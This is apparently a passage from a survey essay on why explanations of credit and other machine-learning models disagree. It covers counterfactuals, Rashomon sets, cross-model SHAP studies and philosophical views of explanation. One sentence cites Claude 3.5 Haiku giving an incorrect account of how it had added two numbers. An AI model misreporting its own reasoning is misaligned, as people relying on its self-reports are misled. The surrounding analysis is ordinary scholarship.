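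All these results are about the worst case. A lender can try every input on any model with ten yes-or-no features, because there are only 1,024, but nobody can do this with a hundred features. Analysts then use whatever is quick to compute for their model: coefficients for a regression, TreeSHAP for boosted trees, and gradients or random sampling for a network. Two explanations may therefore differ in form only because of computing time.

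### How far counterfactual methods agree

A decision can have many counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed using them to explain automated decisions, suggested that several diverse ones may be more helpful than the closest one.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran a range of algorithms on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 features:

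| Algorithm | Features changed |
|---|---|
| DiCE | 1 (other investments) |
| SEDC | 1 (bank account) |
| CBR | 2 |
| NICE, set to change few features | 4 |
| NICE, set to stay close to the applicant | 5 |
| NICE, set to give a plausible applicant | 7 |
| NICE, with no such goal | 8 |
| WIT | 14 |
| GeCo | found none |

Every feature, including the applicant's sex, appears in at least one answer. We can't tell from one applicant how common such differences are, but Brughmans and colleagues, as cited by Goethals and colleagues, found that explanations could also be chosen to include or exclude particular features across multiple datasets and classifiers. The four NICE rows are the most informative because they come from one algorithm with different goals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise reports that methods differ most when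 they optimise for different measures of quality.

Randomness also makes some algorithms give different answers on repeated runs with the same model, input and settings. DiCE returns several answers by design.

This disagreement is milder than the one between scores. A counterfactual is true if the decision flips, which anyone with access to the model can check by entering the changed application. The DiCE and SEDC answers are both true, and an applicant would benefit from seeing both, but the lender chooses which one to show. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that a change to a feature in the model may not correspond to anything a person can do.

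### Does a counterfactual work on another model?

A counterfactual is guaranteed to hold only for the model it was computed from. It can fail on another model that is just as accurate, as the tree, the product x₁x₂ and the regression show. Suppose income and debt are both between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone for whom the model's output is above 0.5.

For an applicant at (0, 0), the smallest change that leads the tree to approve is a move just past both thresholds, to about (0.51, 0.51). The product and the regression both give 0.26 there, so they refuse. All three approve after a change to (1, 1).

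The smallest change fails under other models because it only just crosses one model's boundary, in a region with no real applicants. Models that are accurate on real applicants can still disagree there. A counterfactual that resembles people the lender has approved should transfer better, though it requires a larger change from the applicant. Transfer matters whenever a lender retrains its model between the refusal and the next application. Before giving the advice, the lender can train a few alternative models and check that each would approve the applicant after the suggested change.

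## Different models trained on the same data

A lender that trains several kinds of model on the same loan applications will often find them about equally accurate. It could use any of them, but their explanations may differ even if it applies the same explanation method to each. Some of the difference comes from the shapes of function that each model class can fit, some from correlated features, and some from randomness in training.

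### Many good models for one dataset

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different but equally good models. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same event. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes the effect as one of Breiman's main arguments against the statistical tradition of modelling how data arise. If many models fit equally well, a good fit can't show which of them generated the data.

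The *Rashomon set* makes this precise. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define it as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

Here F is a collection of models, L is the average error on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the smallest error, and θ is the extra error the analyst accepts. F can include one model class, such as trees of depth five, or several.

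Correlation between features enlarges the Rashomon set. Suppose the best linear model for predicting repayment gives income and savings a weight of 0.4 each, all three variables have a variance of 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Moving an amount δ of weight from savings to income raises the mean squared error by 2δ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. If the lender accepts a loss of 0.01 in R², from about 0.61 to 0.60, δ can be as large as 0.22. The Rashomon set then includes a model that gives income a weight of 0.62 and savings 0.18, and another that gives income 0.18 and savings 0.62. If the features were uncorrelated, δ could be only 0.07. With a correlation of 0.99, it could be 0.71, which is enough to make one of the weights negative.

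Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a feature's importance as *model class reliance*, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on that feature among all the good models in a chosen class. They measure reliance by permutation, dividing a model's error after shuffling the feature by its original error. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference.

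The two repayment models above have a reliance on income of 2.9 and 1.2, so the range extends at least from 1.2 to 2.9. Retraining without income would give a third result, an error increase of only 8%, because savings would take over most of income's role. Fisher's range is the most informative of these for someone studying borrowers, because its lower end shows whether every good model has to use income and its upper end shows how much a good model could rely on it. But the range covers only the chosen class of models, so a range over linear models doesn't show how much a good tree might rely on income.

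Real lending data show the same pattern across model classes. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several models on data from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict loan default from 23 features of credit history. The table gives each model's accuracy and its reliance on three of the features. The support vector machine is a classifier with a smooth, curved decision boundary, and the additive risk model combines several small scores into one.

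| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies varied by two to three percentage points between test samples, so the models are about equally accurate. But shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raises the logistic regression's error by 23% and doesn't change the additive model's error. The same method produced all the scores, so the difference comes from the models. Someone who had trained only the logistic regression could easily have concluded that the use of revolving credit is the most important factor in default.

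Rudin and colleagues see the effect mostly as an opportunity, because a lender with many good models can choose one that is easy to explain. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72% on the same data. They also report that noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the Rashomon set. Loan data is therefore likely to have a large one, since two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes.

### Partial dependence and the Rashomon quartet

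Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To compute it for a steady income, an analyst sets income to "steady" for everyone in the dataset, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

PD(x_j) = average of f(x_j, other features) over the dataset

This equals the interventional value function with only x_j known. Plotting it against x_j gives a curve, or profile, that analysts can compare between models of any class.

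The loan tree's average output is 0 without a steady income and 0.5 with one, and 0 with high debt and 0.9 with low debt. The loan regression has exactly the same profiles, but it gives −0.45 to an applicant with no steady income and high debt, while the tree gives 0. The averaging hides the interaction between income and debt, so two models with matching profiles can still be different functions.

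Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, used partial dependence for the opposite purpose, to reveal differences between models that look the same by their accuracy. They simulated 1,000 observations from the formula

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1/3 and each pair among x₁, x₂ and x₃ has a correlation of 0.9. The third feature is not in the formula. They then fitted four models and adjusted the settings and random seeds until all four had an R² of 0.729 on separate test data. They call the result a Rashomon quartet.

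| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | by far the largest coefficient | less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | slightly negative, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | the only feature used; the profile levels off at both ends | unused | unused |
| Random forest | strongest | about half as strong as x₁ | about half as strong as x₁ |
| Neural network | rising profile | as important as x₁ | profile changes direction |

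The linear regression comes closest to the true 3-to-1 ratio of x₁ to x₂ but misses the curve. The tree misses x₂ because x₁ carries most of the same information and, with a maximum depth of three, the tree has no splits left. The forest assigns substantial importance to a feature that has no effect. When Biecek and colleagues put confidence intervals around the profiles, the intervals for different models overlapped very little, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the differences.

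The quartet shows that such differences are possible, but not how common they are, because Biecek and colleagues tuned the data and the models to produce them. The models' predictions are also more alike than the profiles suggest. Given the amount of noise, even a perfect model would have an R² of only about 0.76, so all four models are close to the true curve wherever there are data. Because the features have correlations of 0.9, hardly any observations combine a high x₁ with a low x₂. The models can differ there with almost no loss of accuracy, and partial dependence averages over such combinations. Biecek and colleagues recommend other kinds of profile for correlated features.

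### Same label, different class

The largest comparison across model classes, made by Thackshanaramana in March 2026, used 24 datasets from areas such as health care, finance and criminal justice. The study trained four tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each dataset, all with default settings and three random seeds. For every test case that all five models labelled the same way, it computed each model's SHAP values and the rank correlation between those values for each of the ten pairs of models. This gave 9,351 sets of five explanations and 93,510 pairwise comparisons.

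The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Among the tree models, the three boosting libraries had the highest correlations with one another, at 0.71 to 0.73, and the forest's correlations with them were about 0.6. Five other linear models behaved like the logistic regression, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 among themselves and 0.39 to 0.47 with the tree models.

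Overall, 35.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5, and 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of the top three features. On census income data, the top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the regression. An auditor checking whether sex was among the main factors would therefore usually flag only the regression.

A further experiment added neural networks:

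| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Explanations of two networks agree barely more than those of a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana calls this result "genuinely complicated" and suggests that randomness in training is the reason. The result limits the study's main conclusion, that the model class determines the explanation, to trees and linear models.

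Several features of the study's design probably exaggerate the gap between those two. The five models had to agree only on the label of each test case, so their probabilities could still be far apart. The study excluded nearly a third of the test cases because at least one model gave a different label, so the models compute different functions.

The study also explained the tree models with TreeSHAP and the regression with KernelSHAP. Random error in KernelSHAP was small compared with the differences between models. But the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP treats correlated features differently from KernelSHAP, and the default units can be log-odds for one model and probabilities for another. These differences are systematic, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal them. Running KernelSHAP on all five models would have avoided them.

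The study used LIME in the same way for every model, so the LIME results are a partial check on the SHAP results. On five of the datasets, the average LIME correlation was 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and the regression, a gap of 0.078 compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME approximating every model by a linear one, which makes trees look more like regressions. That is plausible, but we would also expect the gap to shrink if part of it came from using two SHAP estimators.

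Thackshanaramana considers a different experiment the strongest evidence. It trained every model on the same data, then compared XGBoost with the regression and with another XGBoost trained from a different seed. The correlation was 0.369 in the first comparison and exactly 1.000 in the second. The perfect correlation probably comes from comparing a model with an exact copy of itself, and if so, it doesn't rule out chance during training as a cause of disagreement. XGBoost uses the seed only when it samples rows or columns at random, which its default settings don't do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, switched off the sampling and got identical rankings from all 50 of their XGBoost models. The correlation of 0.676 between different tree models is a more realistic standard.

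### Do interactions cause the gap?

The study also includes a theorem with two claims, neither of which holds in general. The first is that trees and linear models must disagree whenever the true relationship contains an interaction between features, and the second is that the disagreement disappears when there is no interaction. The reasoning is that a linear model's SHAP value for one feature never depends on the other features, whereas a tree's can.

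The loan rule is a pure interaction. For each kind of applicant, these are the scores for income and debt:

| Applicant | Loan tree | Loan regression |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | 0.075, 0.475 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Steady income, high debt | 0.025, −0.475 | 0.05, −0.45 |
| No steady income, low debt | −0.675, 0.225 | −0.45, 0.45 |
| No steady income, high debt | −0.225, −0.225 | −0.45, −0.45 |

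The scores differ in size between the two models, but each has the same sign in both. The order of the signed scores is also the same in every row, with a tie in the last. The proof assumes that an interaction reverses the sign of some scores, which never happens here.

Explanations can disagree when a feature has a curved effect, even if the features don't interact. Suppose the target is x₁² + x₂, with both features spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. The best linear model ignores x₁, because the fall in x₁² from −1 to 0 cancels the rise from 0 to 1. A large enough set of trees can follow the curve closely. At the point (1, 0.5), the SHAP values for x₁ and x₂ are about 0.67 and 0.5 for the trees but 0 and 0.5 for the linear model, so the most important feature is x₁ for the trees and x₂ for the linear model.

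Interactions may still contribute to the gap in real data. Agreement between trees and the regression fell as the number of features grew, to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50, and Thackshanaramana interprets this as a sign of more interactions. Agreement may also fall because a rank correlation counts every feature equally. In a text dataset with 856 features, most scores are probably close to zero, and their order is mostly noise.

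### How model classes divide credit

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one or both, and model classes tend to differ in which they use. Grömping noticed this when comparing linear regression with random forests in 2009. The regression's variance shares and the forests' importance scores were strikingly similar in some respects and different in others, and Grömping could explain only some of the differences.

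The forest and LMG results are similar partly because both methods give credit to a feature that adds little or nothing once a stronger related feature is known, as the forest in the quartet did with x₃. A forest sometimes has to split on savings because income isn't among the features it may consider at that split, and LMG adds savings to the regression before income in half of its orders.

In a more general study, Caraker and colleagues call a ranking of features *faithful* to a model if it follows that model's importance scores, *stable* if it is the same for every model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties when two good models order a pair of features in opposite ways.

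To prove this, suppose one model scores income above savings and another scores savings above income. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models. If that is income, the ranking isn't faithful to the second model, and if it is savings, the ranking isn't faithful to the first.

This result nearly restates the assumption, and Caraker and colleagues say they deliberately kept the proof simple. It rules out a full ranking that is true of every good model, so anyone who wants one ranking for all of them has to accept ties or average the scores. It doesn't affect a lender that explains only the model it uses, since a ranking can be both complete and faithful to that model.

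Caraker and colleagues show that some good models must rank two features in opposite orders if the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the population unchanged. If income and savings are interchangeable, for example, swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on income gives an equally accurate model that relies more on savings. Strong correlation alone isn't enough. In data on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, did so in only 2%, because one measurement in that pair was clearly more important than the other.

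#### Predicted and measured ratios

Caraker and colleagues also predict how unevenly each model class divides credit between interchangeable features. Each boosted tree fits the errors of the earlier ones, so once one feature has explained part of the target, its partner can add only what the two don't share. If ρ is their correlation, the predicted ratio of the favoured feature's importance to the other's is

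1/(1 − ρ²)

which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. To test it, they trained XGBoost on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features and compared how often the trees split on each feature:

| Tree depth | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
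| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The measured ratios are all above the prediction at the lowest correlation, but only about an eighth to a quarter of it at the highest. Trees of depth ten favour one feature by more than 2 to 1 even at a correlation of 0.3, so something other than correlation must cause much of the imbalance.

A corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²), fits better. The factor α accounts for one split capturing only part of a feature's signal. In theory, α is 2/π, or about 0.64, for trees with a single split. But with that value the ratio can't exceed 2.75, so the corrected formula no longer predicts that the ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The corrected formula also doesn't fit the deepest trees.

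For the Lasso, which can set weights to zero, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio at any correlation above zero. They assume that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. This is wrong for weak correlations, as the case of two features shows. Let both have a variance of 1, and let c₁ and c₂ be their covariances with the target, with c₁ the larger and both above λ, the strength of the Lasso's penalty on large weights. When the Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), it drops the second feature only if

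(c₂ − λ)/(c₁ − λ) ≤ ρ

If the features are equally useful, the left side is 1, and the Lasso keeps both, with equal weights, at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.3, it drops the second feature only if the left side is 0.3 or less, so the two must differ a lot in usefulness. At 0.95, a difference of 5% can be enough, which chance could easily produce in a small sample. The prediction therefore describes the Lasso fairly well only when features are almost duplicates.

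Random forests should divide credit evenly between interchangeable features, because each tree trains separately and different trees favour different features. The predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues did not test this prediction or the one for the Lasso. They also give no general formula for neural networks, where the division depends on the architecture and the random starting weights.

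The proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The short theorem assumes only that two good models with opposite orders exist. The boosting ratio needs two further assumptions, entered as axioms: how many splits each feature gets, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. In the breast tumour data, the importance per split typically varied by about 35% around its average for trees with one split and by 66% for trees of depth six. The Lasso result likewise assumes that only one feature is kept, and the argument for forests is informal.

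### Retraining the same model

Two models of the same class can also differ because training involves chance, as when a neural network starts from random weights.

The breast tumour data have 30 features, which form 435 pairs. Caraker and colleagues call a pair unstable if the order of its two features changes in more than 10% of cases. When they trained 50 XGBoost models with different seeds and different divisions into training and test data, 37% of the pairs were unstable. When they changed only the seed, 23% were unstable. Part of the apparent effect of retraining therefore came from computing the explanations on different patients.

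Neural networks varied more, with 87% of the pairs unstable across 20 networks. These scores came from KernelSHAP, which is itself random, so Caraker and colleagues also kept one network fixed and changed only the background sample. Only 11% of the pairs were then unstable, so most of the variation came from training. This result fits the low agreement between networks in Thackshanaramana's experiment.

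Permutation importance was also less stable than SHAP. In the same test across XGBoost models, 91% of the pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 97% were also unstable under permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that correlated features cause the instability whatever the method, but the evidence is weak because an overlap of about 91% would be expected by chance.

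To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable. A dataset with many features can easily meet this criterion, because one unstable pair is enough. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. These figures don't measure how often the instability affected the most important features.

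For a lender, the main reason given for a refusal matters more than the full ranking. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason varied across 25 XGBoost models. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, which an applicant may regard as similar reasons.

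They found no unstable correlated pairs in 32,581 real loans from LendingClub. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. The simulated features were much closer to interchangeable, so the 43% is better read as a warning about near-duplicate features than as an estimate for lending in general.

### Telling the causes apart

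Interventional SHAP values depend only on a model's function and the background data, so if two models' exact values differ on the same data, their functions differ. The analyst can then investigate why training produced different functions, because the remedy depends on the cause.

More data won't make explanations agree if the model classes fit different shapes. Biecek and colleagues give an example with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, whose true effect is a steep S-shaped curve. The best straight line through zero has a slope of 1.27. The best tree with one split predicts −0.73 for negative values and 0.73 for positive ones. Both have exactly the same expected error, even with unlimited data, but any small increase in x changes the line's prediction, while only the sign of x affects the tree's. Interactions, correlated features and randomness in training can't explain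 the difference, because the example has none of them. A more flexible model, fitted to enough data, would show that neither description is quite right.

When features are correlated, credit can move between them while their total changes less. An analyst can check for this by adding up the scores within each correlated group and comparing the totals across models. Correlation might explain much of the disagreement in the census data, where the relationship feature includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which reveal both sex and marital status. XGBoost gave the credit to relationship and marital status, and the regression gave it to sex, so the two models may have used much of the same information through different features. An auditor should check this before concluding that only the regression treats men and women differently.

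Chance is the easiest cause of disagreement to test for, because the analyst can retrain one model class with new seeds or on resampled data. If the explanations of two boosted models differ as much as those of a boosted model and a regression, the difference between the classes explains little of the disagreement. The test needs a source of randomness, which XGBoost's default settings don't provide.

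The causes also combine. When features are correlated, several models can be almost equally good, and random training can produce a different one each time. A small dataset increases the number of such models. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on data from 96 experiments in which an electric field draws a polymer solution into very thin fibres. The models, which ranged from linear regressions to tree ensembles and neural networks, predicted the fibres' diameter from four process settings.

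All 21 models ranked the concentration of the solution first, although their accuracy varied. The average rank correlation between models was 0.584, which Mahdian and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. But if every model puts the same feature first and orders the other three at random, the expected correlation is 0.6. So the models agreed, on average, no better than chance on the order of voltage, flow rate and distance. An engineer could reasonably start by adjusting the concentration, but would need new experiments to decide what to adjust next.

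## What counts as an explanation

Many mismatches between explanations arise because the methods measure different things. Whether such a mismatch is a real disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. Philosophers and computer scientists hold at least five views on this, which lead to different advice for a lender.

### One standard for every model

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a neural network is as explainable as a simple model. They draw on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The other three are based on statistical laws that make the event probable, the causes that led to it, and the parts and activities of a mechanism. All four accounts define an explanation by its link to the event. Adding steps to a deduction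 or parts to a mechanism does not break that link, so complexity cannot make an event less explainable. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility thesis.

For the approved loan applicant, the regression's output follows from its formula and the applicant's two values: −0.45 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.95. The ReLU neuron's output likewise follows from its formula and inputs: max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Erasmus and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In a clinic, the network matched expert assessments 90% of the time. Its classification of an image follows from the weights, the pixel values and the rule of choosing the most probable category.

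Nobody could understand that derivation. Erasmus and colleagues regard this as a failure of understanding, which depends on the reader, and their remedy is interpretation. Interpreting an explanation means producing another that is easier to understand, for example by approximating the original or covering fewer cases. If a network has learned to compute |x|, someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace |x| with x. LIME and SHAP also produce explanations that cover fewer cases.

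In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that the thesis is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give. One of Páez's reasons is that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, because many different settings would predict equally well. This seems mistaken, since the owner of a trained network can read every weight from a file. Páez's better point is that Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general, and a list of weights describes only one model. But the coefficients of a regression also describe only one model, so this is no reason to treat networks differently.

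In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) try to answer another objection, raised by Yunus Prasetya. On the unificationist account, a good theory derives many facts from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's did. A description of one network's weights, by contrast, may explain only that network's outputs. Erasmus and Brunet concede this but reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. This reply preserves their thesis but weakens it, because people who ask for an explanation usually want more than a derivation.

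The thesis does help show where explanations begin to disagree. Two correct derivations of the same model's output must reach the same number, but explanations of that model start to differ when people choose what to leave out.

### Explanations for an audience

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez starts from the purpose of explanation, which is to make a model or decision understandable to the people it concerns. In the later paper, Páez treats understanding as an ability, such as the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. The abilities people need depend on their role. A developer has to fix the model, while an applicant has to know how to get approved. So no explanation is best for everyone, and two good ones can differ.

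Páez cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) that tested these abilities. Participants who saw only counterfactuals were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice in new situations. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor but not predict new advice. Páez argues that most users are better served by a simple stand-in for the whole model, such as a small decision tree. The experiment only partly supports this, because the rules did not improve prediction.

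*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that explaining a decision does not require knowledge of internal structure, because people have always explained their decisions without knowing how their brains work. One weakness of this analogy is that an intelligible explanation can be wrong, as was Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added two numbers.

The main danger of the pragmatic view is that an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which develops explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which some faithful explanations mean little to users, while other explanations persuade users because they follow human habits of explaining. Páez's emphasis on ability offers some protection. An applicant who fails both of the lender's tests but hears only about debt will wrongly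 predict approval after paying it off, and this mistake exposes the gap in the explanation. But such a check finds only the errors someone thinks to look for, so users may never notice if a model treats one small group differently.

Erasmus and colleagues also object to making understanding part of the definition of explanation. Students often receive a correct explanation before they understand it, and it is already an explanation at that point.

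### False but useful simplifications

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. It runs as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation, such as LIME's small linear model, computes a different function from the model it explains.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from that model.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably provides little understanding.
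4. Post hoc explanations therefore provide little understanding.

Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but argues that they don't prevent understanding, because respected scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet students who learn the law understand gases better. Biologists use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours.

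A deliberate falsehood of this kind, an idealization, can make a model simple enough to follow. It can also show that a factor hardly matters, by setting its effect to zero, or hide some real influences so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher argues that LIME does all three.

For the loan rule, LIME's linear model with a wide neighbourhood is roughly −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. It correctly shows that income and debt both matter and that the rule treats them alike. But it gives 0.25 to an applicant who passes only one test, which suggests that passing one test earns partial credit, although the rule gives none.

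Someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when its simplifications break down, as physicists do with the gas law, and so cannot tell a harmless simplification from a misleading one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science does not require strict truth, but finds that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods are subject to "idealization failure". Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out success in principle, and admits that many current uses of these methods may be poorly supported, partly because the methods disagree.

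Fleisher also compares AI models to climate change and bat evolution, which scientists can understand only through models. A lender is in a much better position because it can run its credit model on any application and see where the simplified version goes wrong.

### Models that are their own explanation

Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argued in 2019 that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it and discard the model, so an explanation that leaves the model necessary must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Such a model need not be much less accurate, as the seven-leaf tree for FICO's lending data showed.

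Fleisher agrees that this is good advice when a simple model performs equally well. He adds that many developers see an advantage in using neural networks for tasks such as translation and image recognition.

Rudin's argument against post hoc explanations does not fully support her advice to avoid them. It applies to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, such as a stand-in decision tree. The statement "You would have been approved with lower debt" is not meant to reproduce the model, and it can be completely true. An exact Shapley value also leaves out most of what the model does without being false. Rudin's argument shows that short explanations of complicated models are incomplete, which is a much smaller problem than being wrong.

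*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds instead that a trained network that generalises already contains explanations, which researchers can uncover. If they succeed, the result describes the network's own computation rather than approximating it from outside. It is hard to know when they have succeeded, because even a tiny XOR network had thousands of interpretations that passed the standard tests.

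Simple models need interpretation too. Haufe and colleagues object that people who call a model interpretable rarely state which conclusions it supports. A feature may have a regression weight because it carries information about the target or only because it cancels noise, which is the issue in the dispute over suppressor variables. A decision tree's path may include conditions that made no difference to the prediction. Using a simple model removes the difference between the model and its explanation, but someone still has to choose whether to report the weight, the contribution or the counterfactual.

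### Is interpretability the right aim?

According to Erasmus and colleagues, Krishnan's 2020 paper *Against Interpretability* argues that the search for a definition of interpretability is misguided because it treats transparency as the answer to every problem with opaque models, when other solutions may exist. For example, a regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and compare the decisions. That would be more direct than interpreting thousands of SHAP scores.

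Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but reply that it is no reason to abandon the concept of interpretability. Someone who is refused a loan is probably the best example of why. An audit can show that the lender treats men and women alike without explaining why it refused this applicant. Fleisher adds that the lender owes the applicant a justification, and that the justification fails if the decision was based on something else. The lender therefore has to know what the decision was based on.

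### When two explanations conflict

On any view of explanation, two explanations conflict only if they answer the same question about the same object and use the same comparison. The question might be how to divide an output among the features, or what would change a decision. The object might be a function, the particular program that computes it, or the people in the data. The comparison might be with an input of zero, the average applicant, or an approved applicant.

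Bove and colleagues call explanations "incompatible" when they differ because they come from different methods, even if all of them are faithful. But many of these explanations answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. It can be hard to tell whether two explanations answer the same question, because the question is often left unstated. Haufe and colleagues complain that many methods are only algorithms, with no separate statement of the problem they solve, so the problem is defined only by the method.

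When several methods are applied to one model, their results can differ because they use different comparisons. The approved applicant's Shapley values are equal when the baseline is zero, but debt has a higher value when the applicant is compared with all applicants. These results don't conflict, even though the question and the object are the same. If two analysts both compared the applicant with all applicants and got different Shapley values, at least one would have made a mistake.

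The two loan trees compute the same function but are built differently. For an applicant who fails both tests, Saabas's method attributes the refusal to income in one tree and to debt in the other. Each result is correct as a description of its own tree. If the lender offers them as reasons why its rule refused the applicant, they conflict, because both trees implement the same rule. Both are then misleading, because failing either test was enough for a refusal.

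Models trained on the same data can rely on different features. On the FICO data, the logistic regression relied heavily on the share of revolving credit in use, and an additive model did not rely on it at all. Both findings can be true because they describe different models. They conflict only if someone takes them as answers to a question about borrowers, such as whether using more of one's credit leads to default, which can't be settled by either importance score.

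Some conflicts remain even when two methods explain the same output from the same baseline. For example, Shapley values and integrated gradients divided the output of (x₁ + x₂)³ differently between x₁ and x₂. People can settle such a conflict only by agreeing on a more specific rule for sharing credit.

### When the parties have opposed interests

A data scientist debugging a model can look at several explanations and use whichever is most helpful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this cooperative setting with an adversarial one, such as a bank explaining a loan refusal to a customer who may challenge it. The customer can use the explanation only if it is true, but the bank would prefer one that nobody can contest. A false explanation eventually damages trust between people who deal with each other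 for years, but a loan refusal is often a single exchange, so the bank has little to lose.

According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. A bank explaining a decision can therefore influence the reason it gives without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data, and controls the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. To illustrate, they explained one prediction of a 12-feature boosted-tree model in four ways. SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while a score based on DiCE's counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest.

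In the loan example, a lender that does not want to defend the way it assesses income could use the tree that tests debt first. Its decisions would stay the same, and each explanation would be a correct path through the tree, but applicants who fail both tests would be told only about debt. Only applicants with low debt and no steady income would still be told about income.

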